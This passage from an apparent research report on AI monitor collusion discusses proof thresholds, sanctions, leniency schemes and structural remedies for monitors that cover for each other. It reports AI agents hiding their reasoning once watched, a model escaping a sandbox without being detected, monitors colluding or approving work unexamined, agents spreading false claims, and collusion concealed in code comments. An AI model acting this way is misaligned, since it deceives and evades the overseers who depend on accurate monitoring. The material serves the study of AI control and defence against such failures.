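Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record as well. When AISI tested what models can solve without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas no earlier model had gone beyond about six. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. A log that contains no plan to collude is therefore weaker evidence of innocence than it used to be. Apollo Research (2026) notes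 that reading a model's reasoning is also a main way to find out whether it suspects a test, so less complete reasoning makes that suspicion harder to detect too.

An audit cannot rely on actions alone. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

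### How much proof each response needs

The proof an auditor needs depends on what happens next. A response is worthwhile if

probability of guilt > cost of a wrongful response ÷ (cost of a wrongful response + cost of failing to respond to real collusion)

The amounts below are invented, and they assume that the response would prevent the whole loss.

| Response | Cost if the pair is innocent | Cost of not responding if it is guilty | Probability of guilt needed |
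|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the pair and have people review its work | $2,000 | $40,000 | 5% |
| Replace both monitors | $20,000 | $40,000 | 33% |
| Accuse the developer in public | $2 million | $100,000 | 95% |

On these figures, a single flag from the 45 percent probe justifies a pause but not quite replacement. If undetected collusion would cost $400,000 in the system being monitored, the threshold for replacement would drop to 5 percent as well. The low cost of a pause depends on someone else taking over the checking. Switching off two doubtful monitors and leaving the work unchecked could be worse than keeping them.

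Idowu and colleagues similarly propose stronger responses as confidence rises. Low-confidence flags lead to closer scrutiny, medium-confidence findings to an audit or restricted communication, and only high-confidence findings to sanctions.

To accuse a developer, an auditor must show both a high probability that the monitors colluded and that the developer's training was the cause. If an operator's own rule and reward drove the misconduct, as in Cahyono's game, an operator that accused the developer would be blaming it for the operator's own design. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of establishing the cause the attribution problem. Tracing a joint outcome to particular training episodes is extremely hard, and responsibility may be divided among the company that built the base model, the one that adapted it and the platform that ran it.

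### Sanctions and leniency for AI agents

Idowu and colleagues sort the ways people fight collusion into sanctions, leniency, auditing, market design and governance, and they suggest an AI version of each. Their work is conceptual, so most of the proposals lack experimental support.

Sanctions can lower an agent's reward, remove its access to tools or memory, or exclude it from valuable work. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica, Guo and Lerman in which Q-learning sellers lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. Sanctions like this need a measure of wrongdoing that honest agents rarely trigger. There is no obvious measure of this kind for monitors, because penalizing two monitors for giving the same verdict would mostly penalize them for both being right.

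A developer can rename an altered or copied model, so excluding a model works only if the operator tracks which model is behind each name. An agent that the operator regularly resets also has little to lose from being excluded.

Leniency would give immunity to the first agent that reports a collusive arrangement and hands over its logs, with smaller benefits for later reports. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's (2023) version for pricing algorithms. The first seller to cut its price receives a guaranteed income, but only if the others then try to punish it. In theory, the guarantee makes every seller willing to cut first, so prices fall to the competitive level and no seller ever collects the income. An operator could similarly protect the score of any monitor that flags an item its partner has passed, in case the partner retaliates by rejecting its work.

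Agents might file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. A report is also hard to check if it is an agent's own summary instead of a document. Idowu and colleagues also suggest paying bounties to agents that report statistically improbable behaviour by others. Given the base rates above, most such reports would concern innocent pairs unless collusion is common or the test is very strict.

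A more basic problem with leniency is that it only works on agents that know they have something to confess. Two agents that drifted into the same habit may not represent it as collusion. Asking them plain questions about their conduct could work better than offering immunity. The GPT-6-Luna agents that Cahyono questioned answered truthfully, although they had no deal to protect.

All these measures can also suppress useful cooperation. Two monitors that warn each other about a new kind of attack are coordinating, and the operator should want them to. Idowu and colleagues doubt that any universal threshold can separate collusion from useful cooperation, and suggest working out what honest behaviour looks like in each field.

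### Remedies that need no finding of collusion

Some changes to the system are worth making whichever explanation is true. Idowu and colleagues recommend mixing models from different developers, which brings a real but modest gain in independence. Given the correlations that *SynthAVE* measured, two judges from one model family are worth about 1.3 independent votes and two from different families about 1.5. The choice of model also matters. When Cahyono replaced one agent in a GPT-6-Luna pair and kept the reward in place, mutual acceptance returned in 12 of 15 runs with a DeepSeek replacement but in only 6 of 15 with a Gemini one.

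Operators can also limit what monitors know about each other. Idowu and colleagues suggest sealed decisions, changing pseudonyms and delayed or averaged feedback. *RAILS* would rotate verifiers between jobs, which makes a lasting arrangement harder to maintain. Government agencies also rotate their inspectors, partly to stop them from adopting the assumptions of the firms they inspect. The simplest version for monitors is to start each job with an empty memory and keep the full record where only the auditor can read it. But monitors then forget useful lessons too, and restricted channels may leave an agent with no way to report a partner.

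A breach is more informative when the monitor could have obeyed the rule, because that removes one innocent explanation. Before deployment, operators should check whether a fresh monitor can finish its work without breaking the rule.

Rewarding monitors for examining evidence, instead of for reaching the right verdict, removes the advantage of approving work without looking at it. The training in *PROVE* also worked with a reworded rule and different limits on message length.

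An outside check can replace some of the trust placed in monitors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, notes that agreement between agents may come from shared assumptions, deference or covert coordination. It recommends a check whose errors are less correlated with the agents' errors, such as an executable test or a person who knows the true answer. Nakamura and colleagues tested a simple check of this kind in a setting where some agents spread false claims about another agent's availability. Agents accepted 8 of 40 false claims before they could all see a fixed record of the truth, and 0 of 40 afterwards. The lying agents sent about as many messages as before, so the check worked without stopping or identifying them.

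Governance supports the other measures. Idowu and colleagues want the team that tunes agents for performance to have no control over the thresholds for detecting collusion. They also recommend random audits as well as audits triggered by flags, so that agents cannot predict when they will be audited.

### When a finding is still needed

For future work, it is often reasonable to stop here, as someone who follows Kaplow in judging conduct by its effects might, because the operator can repair the system without knowing why it failed. But the cause affects which past approvals need rechecking. Suppose two monitors have approved 20,000 code changes. If they share a blind spot for errors that occur when two processes run at once, people may need to recheck the 800 changes that involve such processes. If they had agreed to pass any change shorter than 50 lines, 9,000 changes might be suspect, and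 most of the 800 could be irrelevant. An operator that cannot tell which happened has to recheck both groups or accept the risk in one of them.

The cause also determines who else is affected. A habit that two monitors picked up from one operator's reward affects only that operator. But if the model learned in training to cover for other agents, every customer that uses it as a monitor has the same problem, and the developer needs good evidence before retraining or withdrawing the model.

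General remedies may also fail against monitors that collude deliberately. Using monitors from different suppliers and giving them short memories makes collusion harder to sustain, but two capable agents could re-establish it through comments in the code they review. An operator that never investigates would see fewer shared misses after the change and might conclude the problem was solved, when the monitors had only become better at hiding it.
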